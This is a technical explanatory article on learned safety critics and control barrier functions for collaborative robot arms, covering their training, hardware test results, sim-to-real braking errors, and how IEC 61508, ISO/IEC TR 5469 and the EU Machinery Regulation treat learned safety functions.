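Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined a safety critic as an estimate of the discounted probability of a future failure. The designer first decides what counts as a failure, for instance any contact between the arm and a person. The indicator I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 if it is not. If the arm takes action a in state s and then carries on under its usual controller, the critic should output

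Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × E[γ I(s₁) + γ² I(s₂) + …].

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A run ends at its first failure, so Q lies between 0 and 1.

Nobody can list all the futures, so training relies on the fact that the value now has to agree with the value one step later:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)],

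where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is called a Bellman equation. A simulator runs the arm through many episodes, some of which end in collisions, and stores every step. For each stored step, the training program calculates the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. With γ = 0.99, the step just before a collision is pulled towards 0.99, the step before that towards 0.98, and so on. The critic needs examples of failure to learn from, which is the main reason for training it in simulation.

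The discount also means that the critic's output is not a plain probability. Suppose the example arm's controller makes 50 decisions a second and γ is 0.99. A collision that is certain to happen in one second then scores only 0.61, and the score does not reach a threshold of 0.8 until 0.44 seconds before impact. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a fixed object, it is then 0.44 metres away, which is enough because it needs 0.35 metres to react and brake. But even a perfectly trained critic would act too late if a worker were also walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, because the gap would be 1.14 metres and the two would close 1.23 metres before the arm stopped.

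*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) studies a version without the discount, in which every state-action pair is either safe (0) or bound to lead to failure (1). Without the discount, the equation has more than one solution, including a critic that labels everything unsafe.

A designer can use a critic as a filter by setting a threshold ε on its score. Srinivasan and colleagues' program samples several actions from the task controller, discards those the critic scores above ε and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest score. Other designs replace the task controller's action. Recovery RL (2021), for example, switches to a separately trained recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high.

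Srinivasan and colleagues proved that such a filter keeps the discounted failure probability below ε, but the proof relies on four assumptions that they did not impose in their experiments. The critic must be exactly right. Its training data must cover every state and action that the robot later encounters. Every safe state must have an action that leads to another safe state, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above ε. If the simulator never generated a kneeling worker, encountering one violates the coverage assumption. A worker who runs at the arm may leave it with no safe action, which would violate the third assumption.

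Much of the early evidence came from simulation, although *Recovery RL* also tested its method on a physical robot. Srinivasan and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster with the critic, and about three times as often without it. *MESA* (2021) trained its critic on the same kind of discounted target. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained its critic to be pessimistic but still recorded failures with the threshold at zero, mainly because the network was inaccurate early in training.

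*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic on a real Indy7, a six-joint collaborative arm. A depth camera beside the table feeds a network that estimates which parts of the workspace are occupied and how likely a collision is. A conventional method calculates the joint positions precisely until the collision score rises above 0.8, when a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over and moves the arm out of the way.

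Lee and colleagues measured collision rates in simulation, with 50 trials per condition. The arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it hit 6% of those moving at 0.2 metres per second and 36% of those moving at 0.4, the fastest speed tested and a quarter of walking speed. A conventional avoidance method that knew the obstacle's exact position still collided in 18% of trials at the higher speed, so the critic and its camera are only part of the difficulty. The simulator paused during computation, so the rates leave out the effect of computing delays.

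### Barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns each state a margin, and the safe set is every state where h is at least 0. Checking the sign of h is not enough, because an arm at the edge of the set may already be moving too fast to stay inside. The filter therefore limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.

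For h to qualify as a control barrier function, some permitted command has to satisfy this condition in every state. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes the requirement as

max over u of ∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here f(x) is how the state x changes by itself, B(x)u is the effect of command u, and ∇h(x) converts both into a change in the margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the main theorem, which is that if h is a control barrier function and its slope is not zero at the edge of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the system inside the set. Some earlier versions did not let h decrease anywhere, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes as too restrictive inside the safe set. Under that rule, the example arm could never move towards the bench.

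The filter solves a small optimisation at every control step. Among all commands that meet the condition, it finds the one closest to what the task controller asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Suppose that the arm follows velocity commands instantly, that h is the distance to the worker's hand minus 10 centimetres, and that α is 2 per second. With the hand 30 centimetres away, h is 0.20 metres and the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the task controller commands 0.7 metres per second towards the hand and 0.5 sideways, the filter reduces the 0.7 to 0.4 and leaves the sideways motion alone. A command to approach at 0.3 would pass unchanged. Real arms have inertia, so a usable h also has to account for the braking distance.

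### Training a network as a barrier function

An engineer can write a formula for the distance between an arm and a hand, but would struggle to write one for whether an open bag is about to spill. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a barrier function to keep a Franka arm from spilling an open bag of sweets as it picks the bag up using camera images.

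Nakamura and colleagues first trained a model that compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each action. People labelled recorded images as spilled or not spilled, and a second network learned to output a positive margin for images without a spill and a negative margin for images with one. An ordinary classifier's output jumps abruptly between the two, so the filter can't react until the last moment. They therefore penalised steep changes, which reduced the largest jumps by 86% in a simulated driving test.

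A third network is a critic of a different kind. It estimates the worst margin that will ever occur if the arm takes a given action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. With z for the compressed images and ℓ(z) for the margin, its Bellman equation is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a′ of E[Q(z′, a′)]}.

This network serves as the barrier function, and a higher score means a safer action, unlike in Srinivasan and colleagues' critic. At each step the filter samples thousands of actions and keeps those that score at least a fixed fraction, such as 85%, of the safest known action's score. It then picks the one closest to the task controller's choice. Checking 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds.

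A true barrier function has to satisfy two conditions without exception. The set where it is positive must contain no failed state, and every state in that set must have an action that keeps the system there. Training a critic only reduces its average error on the states in the data. It also uses a predicted next state instead of the real one, and a discount γ below 1, although the equation is exact only as γ approaches 1. The search over sampled actions can miss a safe one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations rule out a formal guarantee. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a similar critic for a humanoid robot in *FAITH*, and likewise call it a "learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

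The filter's performance depends heavily on the critic's training data. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic only on cautious behaviour, the filter had to evaluate task actions that were rare in that data, and the arm spilled the bag in 20% of trials of a deliberately unsafe lift.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested a learned safety function on a Flexiv industrial arm that carried a heavy payload around a virtual obstacle. The researchers used it both as a filter and as a constraint inside the motion planner. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah et al., 2026) reported a much longer test, in which a robot hand turned objects to 4,800 target positions over 13.3 hours. The filter in that test is a network that adds a small correction to every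 action, without a threshold or a barrier condition.

| Hardware test | Failure | Trials per method | Rate without learned constraint | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Spilled bag | 60 | 62% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, as a filter | Collision with virtual obstacle | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, in the planner | Collision with virtual obstacle | 10 | 70% | 20% |
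| Chuang and colleagues, motion capture | Dropped object | 1,200 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Chuang and colleagues, wrist camera | Dropped object | 1,200 | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Nakamura and colleagues' filter also raised the share of successful lifts from 38% to 80%. A simpler filter, which switched to a safe policy whenever the critic's score fell too low, also prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials. The 62% spill rate without a filter is not typical of normal work, because one of the starting positions always led to a spill. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be nearly 5%.

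In simulation, Chuang and colleagues compared their correction network with critic-based filters. The hand dropped a rubber duck in 9.1% of attempts without a filter, 4.5% with the correction network and 8.2% with a critic that switched policies at a threshold. The researchers suggest that many drops follow a barely visible change in finger motion, which makes them hard for a critic to predict in time. On the real hand, the best combination of sensor and filter still dropped four objects in 3.3 hours. The task was deliberately difficult, but for comparison, PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

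### When the real arm brakes less well

A constraint can be exactly right in simulation and wrong on the robot. For an arm moving towards an obstacle, a natural barrier function is the distance left minus the braking distance:

h = d − v² / (2a).

Suppose the simulated arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, but the real arm, with worn brakes or a heavier part, brakes at only 2.0. The arm is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.22 metres from the worker's hand.

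| | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Braking distance from 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| Margin at 0.22 m | +0.02 m | −0.03 m |

The filter calculates a margin of 2 centimetres. Even if the arm brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it is 3 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. It reaches the hand at 0.35 metres per second, about twice the 0.16 calculated earlier for a hand trapped against the bench.

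Monitoring h during the stop would not help, because the warning is needed before braking begins. On the real arm, the calculated margin falls by 2 centimetres for every 10 centimetres the arm travels, so it reaches zero when the arm is 12 centimetres from the hand and moving at 0.77 metres per second. By then the arm is already braking at full strength.

An engineer who measures the real deceleration can replace the 2.5 in a formula with 2.0, or with something lower to be cautious. In a network trained in the same simulator, the assumed 2.5 is spread over all the weights, so correcting it means changing the simulator and retraining. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier function can keep a disturbed system inside a relaxed version of the safe set. The designer has to know how large the disturbances can get and add enough margin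 to cover them.

*VertexCBF* (2026) took this approach with a learned barrier function for a wheeled robot. The network assumed ideal wheels, but the real robot's tyres slipped and its sensors were noisy and slow. To compensate, the training used radii for the robot and pedestrians that were a few centimetres larger than the real ones. In ten trials, people deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it avoided all of them. In the trial the paper describes in detail, the barrier value became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed, so the extra centimetres were probably needed.

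Safety does not always decline on real hardware. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot stayed safe in 99.1% of simulated runs and 99.2% of 500 real ones, although it completed its task less often. The laboratory matched the simulated layout, and the robot had no heavy load to brake.

With a planning horizon of 12 steps, Wang and colleagues' filter for a robot arm avoided the obstacle in 90% of simulated runs but only four of ten real ones. The success rate of the planner without the learned function also fell, from 83% to 30%, so the network cannot be the only cause. The speed limits and timing also differed between the two tests.

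Perception errors can make a safety filter less effective. Chuang and colleagues' wrist-camera filter reduced drops from 37 to 6 over three of the objects, but only from 51 to 40 for a wineglass, whose position the network often misjudged on the real hand.

### Derived, valid and safety-rated

Descriptions of safety filters often conflate three separate questions: whether the constraint was derived or learned, whether its guarantee holds for the real robot, and whether the filter runs on safety-rated hardware and software.

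| Constraint | Origin | Guarantee on the real robot | Safety-rated hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified speed and separation monitoring (SSM) in the example cell | Derived | Holds if the stopping data and sensor coverage are worst-case | Yes |
| Parma and colleagues' barrier function | Derived | Does not always hold | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues' barrier function | Learned | None, but no spills in 60 trials | No |
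| Wang and colleagues' safety function | Learned | None, with collisions in testing | No |

A hand-derived constraint can be invalid. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) compared hand-derived and learned barrier functions on a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft. At its most permissive setting, the derived function classed 235 of 288 fast starts as safe, but the aircraft crashed from 84 of them. The learned function accepted 70 starts, and none led to a crash. At a stricter setting, the derived function accepted 24 starts, also without a crash. The permissive version of the derived function therefore did not meet the definition of a barrier function for that aircraft.

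Real hardware introduces further errors. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) added a derived filter to a humanoid robot whose controller had already been trained to respect joint limits. The filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, but a safety function that allows nearly one violation per second would fail any assessment.

Safety-rated hardware cannot correct a badly trained network. A correct rule running on an office computer may work for years without anyone knowing how often the computer will fail.

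### A barrier function built from the separation rule

Parma and colleagues' controller is a good test of these distinctions because it contains no learned constraint and starts from the SSM rule itself. Instead of the rule's fixed walking speed, Parma and colleagues use the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the distance throughout the reaction and braking time. The barrier function is the smallest predicted distance minus the 0.25-metre allowance C:

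h = d_min − C.

A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body. The optimisation has one barrier condition for each pair of a body point and an arm point, and the computer solves it 500 times a second. If no command satisfies all the conditions, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow.

They built two controllers around this function. Method I tracks the planned path as closely as the barrier allows but does not limit how far the arm may swerve. Method II can also slow the arm along its path, and it limits how far each joint may deviate. For comparison, a conventional SSM controller kept to the path and adjusted only the speed. All three ran the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds (just over four hours) with the same recorded human movements.

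| | Conventional SSM | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Mean speed scaling (1 = planned speed) | 0.15 | Not applicable | 0.81 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |

The conventional controller took about six minutes per lap, and Method II took about 19 seconds. Method I was faster, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. Method II's nineteenfold speedup may not carry over to other robot cells, because it depends on how close the recorded person stayed to the arm and because an automated search had tuned the controller settings partly for speed.

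On a real UR10e arm, Method II kept the mean path error to 1.1 centimetres, compared with 2.3 for Method I. The barrier value h still became negative at times. In some of these intervals the arm was already backing away from a person who was approaching quickly. In others it was still moving towards the person, because h had fallen faster than the prediction allowed for and the motors could not reverse the arm at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance C, which would reduce the speed somewhat.

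Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore applies to the model, in which people accelerate steadily and the arm responds as calculated. It does not account for the chance that a part of the system fails. A ZED 2 camera and body-tracking software provide the position data, and a radar-camera unit cross-checks them. The calculation runs in Python on a desktop computer under Ubuntu, an ordinary operating system, and ROS 2, an open-source robot software framework. This chain has no calculated probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd), and the software's development did not follow the process that the safety standards require. If the program freezes, it cannot command the emergency braking.

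The solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. After a miss, the controller repeats its previous command. A single repeat is almost certainly harmless, but an assessor would want to know the longest possible run of misses, and a general-purpose operating system gives no firm upper limit.

These obstacles are easier to remove than those facing a neural network. A reviewer can read the formula, check its derivation and test it at chosen speeds and distances. An engineer could rewrite it for a safety controller and feed it from a certified tracking system, if that system also supplied trustworthy speeds and accelerations. Until somebody does this, the cell needs a separate certified SSM function. If that function enforces the conventional speed limit, it will slow the arm and probably remove most of the gain from 41 laps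 to 789.

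## What "not credited" means in the functional safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard, does not forbid AI in safety functions outright, although a neural network would probably still fail an assessment under it. Engineers who insist on a separate certified function often say that the standards do forbid AI. Lundteigen makes the same claim in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course chapter, writing that the 2010 edition "does not permit the use of artificial intelligence".

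A learned function that fails usually gets no credit. Credit is the risk reduction an assessor accepts from a function in the safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough. An uncredited function may still run and prevent accidents, but the assessor calculates the risk as if it were absent. Suppose the learned constraint in the example cell prevented nine in ten of the dangerous approaches between arm and worker. Each Safety Integrity Level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of risk reduction, so with full credit the integrator could argue for a protective stop at SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. Without credit, the stop has to reach SIL 2 by itself.

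The most detailed guidance on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It and the older standards take four different positions on learned safety functions:

| Position | Effect on the designer | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The ordinary requirements apply in full | ISO 13849-1:2023 and, it appears, ISO 10218:2025 |
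| Discouragement | The designer has to justify the technique to the assessor | IEC 61508-3:2010, for two techniques from SIL 2 upwards |
| Prohibition | No justification is enough | Some standards that TR 5469 mentions but does not name |
| Admission under extra conditions | The designer has to meet further requirements | TR 5469 and the drafts of IEC 61508's third edition |

### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508-3

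Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has an annex that grades techniques for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. The disputed entry, in Table A.2 on software architecture, reads in full "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It is graded neutral at SIL 1, which *AI at work* (2021) describes as "neither recommended nor not recommended", and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

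Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, applies these grades to all AI. The evidence better supports a narrower reading, in which the entry covers only AI that handles faults in the control system. The neighbouring rows cover other ways for software to handle such faults, including error-detecting codes, retries and graceful degradation. The entry also refers to a passage in Part 7 about AI that helps to forecast and correct faults. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes this passage and concludes that the entry means AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable. A committee that wants to cover all AI can easily write a broader entry, such as the row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" that a railway software standard contains, according to iTeh's *Railway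 Applications*.

A safety critic that predicts collisions does not correct faults in the control system, so the entry does not seem to cover a critic with frozen weights, which stay fixed once it enters service. A critic that keeps learning falls under the next row, "Dynamic reconfiguration", which is also not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. TR 5469 gives an individual robot's learning as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, because it changes the weights. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats repeated learning the same way. The protective stop in the example cell needs SIL 2, so the standard recommends against using a critic that learns on the robot for it, though in a different row from the one people usually cite.

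The designer may still use a technique graded "not recommended" if the safety plan records the reasons and the assessor agrees with them. The reasons must refer to desirable properties listed in another annex, such as a correct specification and predictable behaviour. In its checklist for software assessors, the 61508 Association (2023) requires designers to justify their choice of techniques at every SIL, even for techniques with a neutral grade.

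Lundteigen bases the claim about AI on four properties that neural networks have difficulty with: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. These weaknesses are good reasons to expect an assessor to refuse credit, but they are not a rule against AI.

IEC 61508-3 also has two routes to credit for existing software that was not developed to the standard. Under the "proven in use" route, the supplier must document how many copies are running, for how many hours and with what faults. The new use must resemble the old one, and the supplier must compare the record statistically with the failure rate for the SIL. Under the other route, the supplier writes a full specification afterwards, reviews and tests all parts of the code, and identifies every credible way it could fail.

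A frozen critic could accumulate operating hours in many cells, but those hours might be irrelevant to a new cell with a different camera angle or different work. Retraining also creates a new version, and the 61508 Association requires a quantitative justification for combining the records of several versions. The association's checklist excludes any existing software element from a safety-related system if no evidence supports its assessment. This is the clearest basis in the current standard for not crediting a learned constraint, and it applies equally to undocumented conventional software.

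### Silence in the machinery standards

The integrator of the example cell would normally start with ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and this is true of ISO 13849-1:2023. ISO 10218:2025 also appears to have no requirements specific to machine learning. It sets the level a safety function must reach but does not prescribe the technology.

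The usual software requirements still apply even if a standard doesn't mention neural networks. According to *AI at work*, both ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 derive from IEC 61508. Someone who builds a neural network into a safety controller will therefore probably end up using IEC 61508-3, whichever standard they started from.

Earlier guidance on AI did not help much either. According to *AI at work*, ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI, only refers designers to conventional safeguards such as light barriers for safety-critical functions. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, found "no usable information" on AI in IEC 61508 and presented the forthcoming TR 5469 as a way to bridge this gap.

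### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways: by its influence on a safety function, and by how well existing methods can assure it. The usage levels describe the influence:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A critic stops the arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system without making automatic decisions | A network diagnoses brake wear |
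| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A program generates the stop logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, without automatic decision-making | A program suggests test cases |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A critic slows the arm early, so the certified stop has to act less often |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer chooses how to grip a part |

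The other scale has three Technology Classes, which are unrelated to the two robot classes in ISO 10218. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known methods can achieve that reduction.

A single component may contain elements from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I because a reviewer can check them like other code. The trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

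A trained model can also reach Class I if engineers analyse and verify the learned parameters, or extract a rule from them and confirm it. They can then treat the result as ordinary engineering knowledge. For example, a network might learn from test runs how braking distance depends on speed and payload. If an engineer turns its output into a short formula and checks it against measurements, the existing standards apply to the formula. TR 5469 describes this kind of analysis or extraction as difficult for complex networks.

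The two scales combine as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | An appropriate set of extra requirements applies | No suitable methods known | Not allowed |
| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Possible |

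The last column comes from the notes to the table. The main text is less strict and only advises careful consideration before using a self-adapting system at levels A to C. TR 5469 also presents the whole scheme as an example. But the table gives an assessor no support for accepting online learning in a safety function.

### Classifying the example arm's safety critic

Suppose the example arm has a frozen critic that estimates danger from camera images and can open the contactors. If the protective stop depends on the critic, the critic is at level A1. A large image network is Class II at best, so the integrator would need an appropriate set of extra requirements and evidence that the critic meets them. If no such set exists for this network, the critic is Class III and cannot perform the function.

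The integrator may instead leave the protective stop to the light curtain and use the critic only to slow the arm earlier. The critic is then at level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. Level C is the formal equivalent of "not credited". The table still requires extra measures for Class II at this level and has no solution for Class III, so a certified stop does not automatically make an uncredited critic acceptable.

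If the critic keeps learning on the robot, only level D remains. The integrator then has to show that nothing the critic learns can affect the safety function. Running the critic on a separate computer prevents it from overwriting the safety controller's memory, but the critic might still affect the safety function by changing how often the certified stop has to act.

The contactors' mean time to dangerous failure is 2,000 years at 5,000 operations a year. It would fall to 50 years if the arm's behaviour changed so much that the stop acted 200,000 times a year. The integrator could base the calculation on 100,000 operations a year, which gives 100 years, and have the safety controller lock the arm out if the stop acts more often than that. With such a limit, there is a reasonable case for level D. The arm's task controller needs the same treatment because it also keeps learning.

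The arm can still improve at levels A to C if the learning is offline. It could record data in the cell while engineers train a new version elsewhere, test it and install it as a frozen replacement. TR 5469 distinguishes such managed updates from a robot's individual learning. It recommends planning for model changes during development, with a protocol that defines what triggers a change and how engineers respond. They also have to analyse the impact of each change and repeat the affected tests. Such updates might be practical every few months.

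### Five obstacles to verification

TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying models that learn from data, which together are a reason not to credit a learned function. Existing standards rely on a specification, separate checks for each hazard, adequate test coverage, predictable behaviour and conditions that stay the same as in testing. If a learned function lacks these, the existing methods cannot show that it is safe enough.

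The strength of the argument depends on the network. A small frozen network might take only three inputs (the distance to the worker, the arm's speed and the mass of the part it is carrying) and output either "stop" or "continue". With two hidden layers of 16 units each, it would have 353 weights and biases.

In machine learning, the training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to minimise) take the place of a specification written in advance. Nobody can completely describe how a worker in danger looks in a camera image. But the separation formula does give the small network a specification, which is that the arm must stop whenever it is closer to the worker than the distance required at that speed and payload.

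In this example, it would usually be better for the safety controller to run the formula instead of a network. A network is more useful where the correct output is hard to calculate but its safety is easy to check. For instance, a network might learn a close estimate of the stopping distance from thousands of tests, while the specification only requires that the estimate never falls below the worst measured value.

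In a conventional design, one measure might deal with trapped hands and another with high speed, and engineers can test each separately. Training mixes these measures, so the learned behaviour cannot be separated into parts. Extra images of kneeling workers may improve the response to kneeling but worsen the response to people standing at the edge of the picture. In the small network, each hazard corresponds to a range of inputs, such as a heavy part at high speed, and a tester can check that range on the finished weights. Retraining could still change the network's behaviour in another range, so the tester would have to repeat every check, but this takes little time.

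**Limited test coverage.** The branches of a conventional program correspond to some extent to the cases in its specification, so testers can use its structure to choose tests. A network's weights do not correspond to cases in this way. Testers cannot try every possible image, because the number of different 640 by 480 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has about 740,000 digits. For the small network, a tester can divide 3 metres of distance into centimetres, 2 metres per second of speed into hundredths, and 10 kilograms of payload into tenths. That gives about six million combinations, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. The tester must also rule out errors between those points, for example by proving a limit on how quickly the output can change.

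**Unpredictability.** TR 5469 says that the algorithm is often deterministic but that its output can seem random in a complex environment. A frozen network gives the same output for the same numbers if the hardware and arithmetic are fixed. The output can still be surprising, because two inputs that look alike to a person can produce different outputs. If the network has only three input variables, an engineer can plot the boundary between "stop" and "continue" and look for isolated patches where the network is wrong.

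**Drift.** Conditions may change after training. In a similar example in TR 5469, a model calculates how near an operator may come, and the machine later runs faster than the model allows for. Freezing the small network's weights would not prevent such an error. Worn brakes would also cause one, as they do with a conventional separation distance, and the same regular brake tests can reveal the wear. The safety controller can also stop the arm if its speed or payload is outside the tested range.

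For a network this small, the obstacles are therefore either absent or similar to those in conventional software. An assessor could reasonably treat it as Class I if the analysis covered its whole input range. But if a camera and another neural network measured the distance to the worker, that second network would have all five problems. A certified scanner or radar would avoid this, although the small network could then respond only to what the sensor detects.

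### Extra requirements for Class II

Camera-based critics need a different kind of evidence. TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it, and processing new inputs to produce an output. For each stage, the designers choose the properties they want, such as robustness or transparency, find methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. They must then argue that meeting these criteria together keeps risk within the overall limit.

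The test data have to satisfy four criteria, which all start from the hazard analysis. In the example cell, an engineer might apply them to a worker who kneels to pick up a dropped part:

- The data must include kneeling workers, because the hazard analysis identified that situation.
- They must cover its reasonable variations, such as different clothing, lighting and positions beside the bench.
- For each variation, there must be enough sufficiently diverse examples.
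- The critic's output must stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

These criteria would expose the upright-only training set described earlier if the hazard analysis had included kneeling, but they cannot reveal a situation that the analysis missed. TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly for this reason, and warns that good accuracy scores alone do not demonstrate safety.

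*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the usual procedure, in which engineers determine a SIL and then look up the matching measures in the standard's tables, can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes using an assurance case instead, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. The proposal was discussed in a workshop with industry, German accident insurers and standardisation experts.

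*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* also considers the existing requirements unworkable for machine learning and calls for new safety concepts, since no standard process exists for controlling risk during learning and relearning. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* stays closer to current practice. It proposes reducing random failures in the usual way and then assessing the network as a complicated mathematical model, with analysis of the model as a main part of the work.

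Assurance cases fit learned functions better than tables do, but tables make assessments more consistent. Two assessors with the same table will look for roughly the same evidence, whereas with an assurance case they may disagree about whether 10,000 images of kneeling workers are enough. A manufacturer could also choose the argument that suits the evidence it already has. An agreed set of minimum requirements would limit both problems, and the standards committees are now writing one.

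TR 5469 cannot fill that role because it is purely informative and nobody has to comply with it, although courts may still take it as evidence of good practice, as Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. TR 5469 describes AI as a component that contains knowledge and supplies, for instance, a prediction. Ladkin argues that this description does not fit adaptive control, in which a network changes the commands to the actuators and may go on learning. The description fits a critic whose score triggers a stop better than it fits a learned filter that continually alters the arm's motion, so the guidance may leave out some of the filter's risks. However, prediction is only an example in TR 5469, and Ladkin did not examine other kinds of output.

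### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 will bring the technology classes into the standard. The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, includes Class I software, and includes Class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification that builds on TR 5469. Unlike under the 2010 edition, a suitable learned function could comply without the designer having to argue around an entry about fault correction.

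The treatment of Class III is less clear. The draft of Part 1 mentions it only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A processor could therefore have a SIL 2 rating while the Class III network on it has none. The draft scope of Part 3, also from BSI, names Classes I, II and III in a garbled sentence that leaves it unclear whether the standard applies to Classes II and III. It would be unwise to read this as admitting Class III, because TR 5469 defines the class by the lack of adequate methods.

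The third edition is not yet in force, so the 2010 text still applies. DPS, the Albanian standards body, records that the final text of Part 3 was ready for formal approval on 1 June 2026. According to Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November, but the catalogue still lists it as in development and gives no result. Genorma gives the same information for Part 7, which has a revised annex on proven-in-use evidence. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027.

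Part 1 will probably contain few technical requirements for AI of its own. Genorma's summary of the changes mentions a clarified scope and references to external guidance. For Class II, most of the detail therefore has to come from TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part of TS 22440 covers requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and for AI used as a development tool. Designers are meant to use it with the existing safety standards.

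TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) record *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If IEC 61508 appears first, it will formally allow Class II before designers have the complete specification they need to comply. In the meantime, a manufacturer seeking credit for a learned function would do better to keep the network small enough to qualify as Class I and freeze it before the assessment.

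## European law and the learned safety components certified so far

Freezing a network before sale may also affect who has to assess it under European law. The standards described so far are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a manufacturer may protect people without following ISO 13849, although a customer or court may ask why. From 20 January 2027, however, anyone who puts a new machine on the market in the European Union must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. This also applies to companies that build machines for their own use, so a factory that assembles the example cell itself counts as its manufacturer.

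### What a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer

The law sets broad aims, for instance that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and leaves most of the engineering to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, a machine that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method but has to demonstrate compliance without this presumption.

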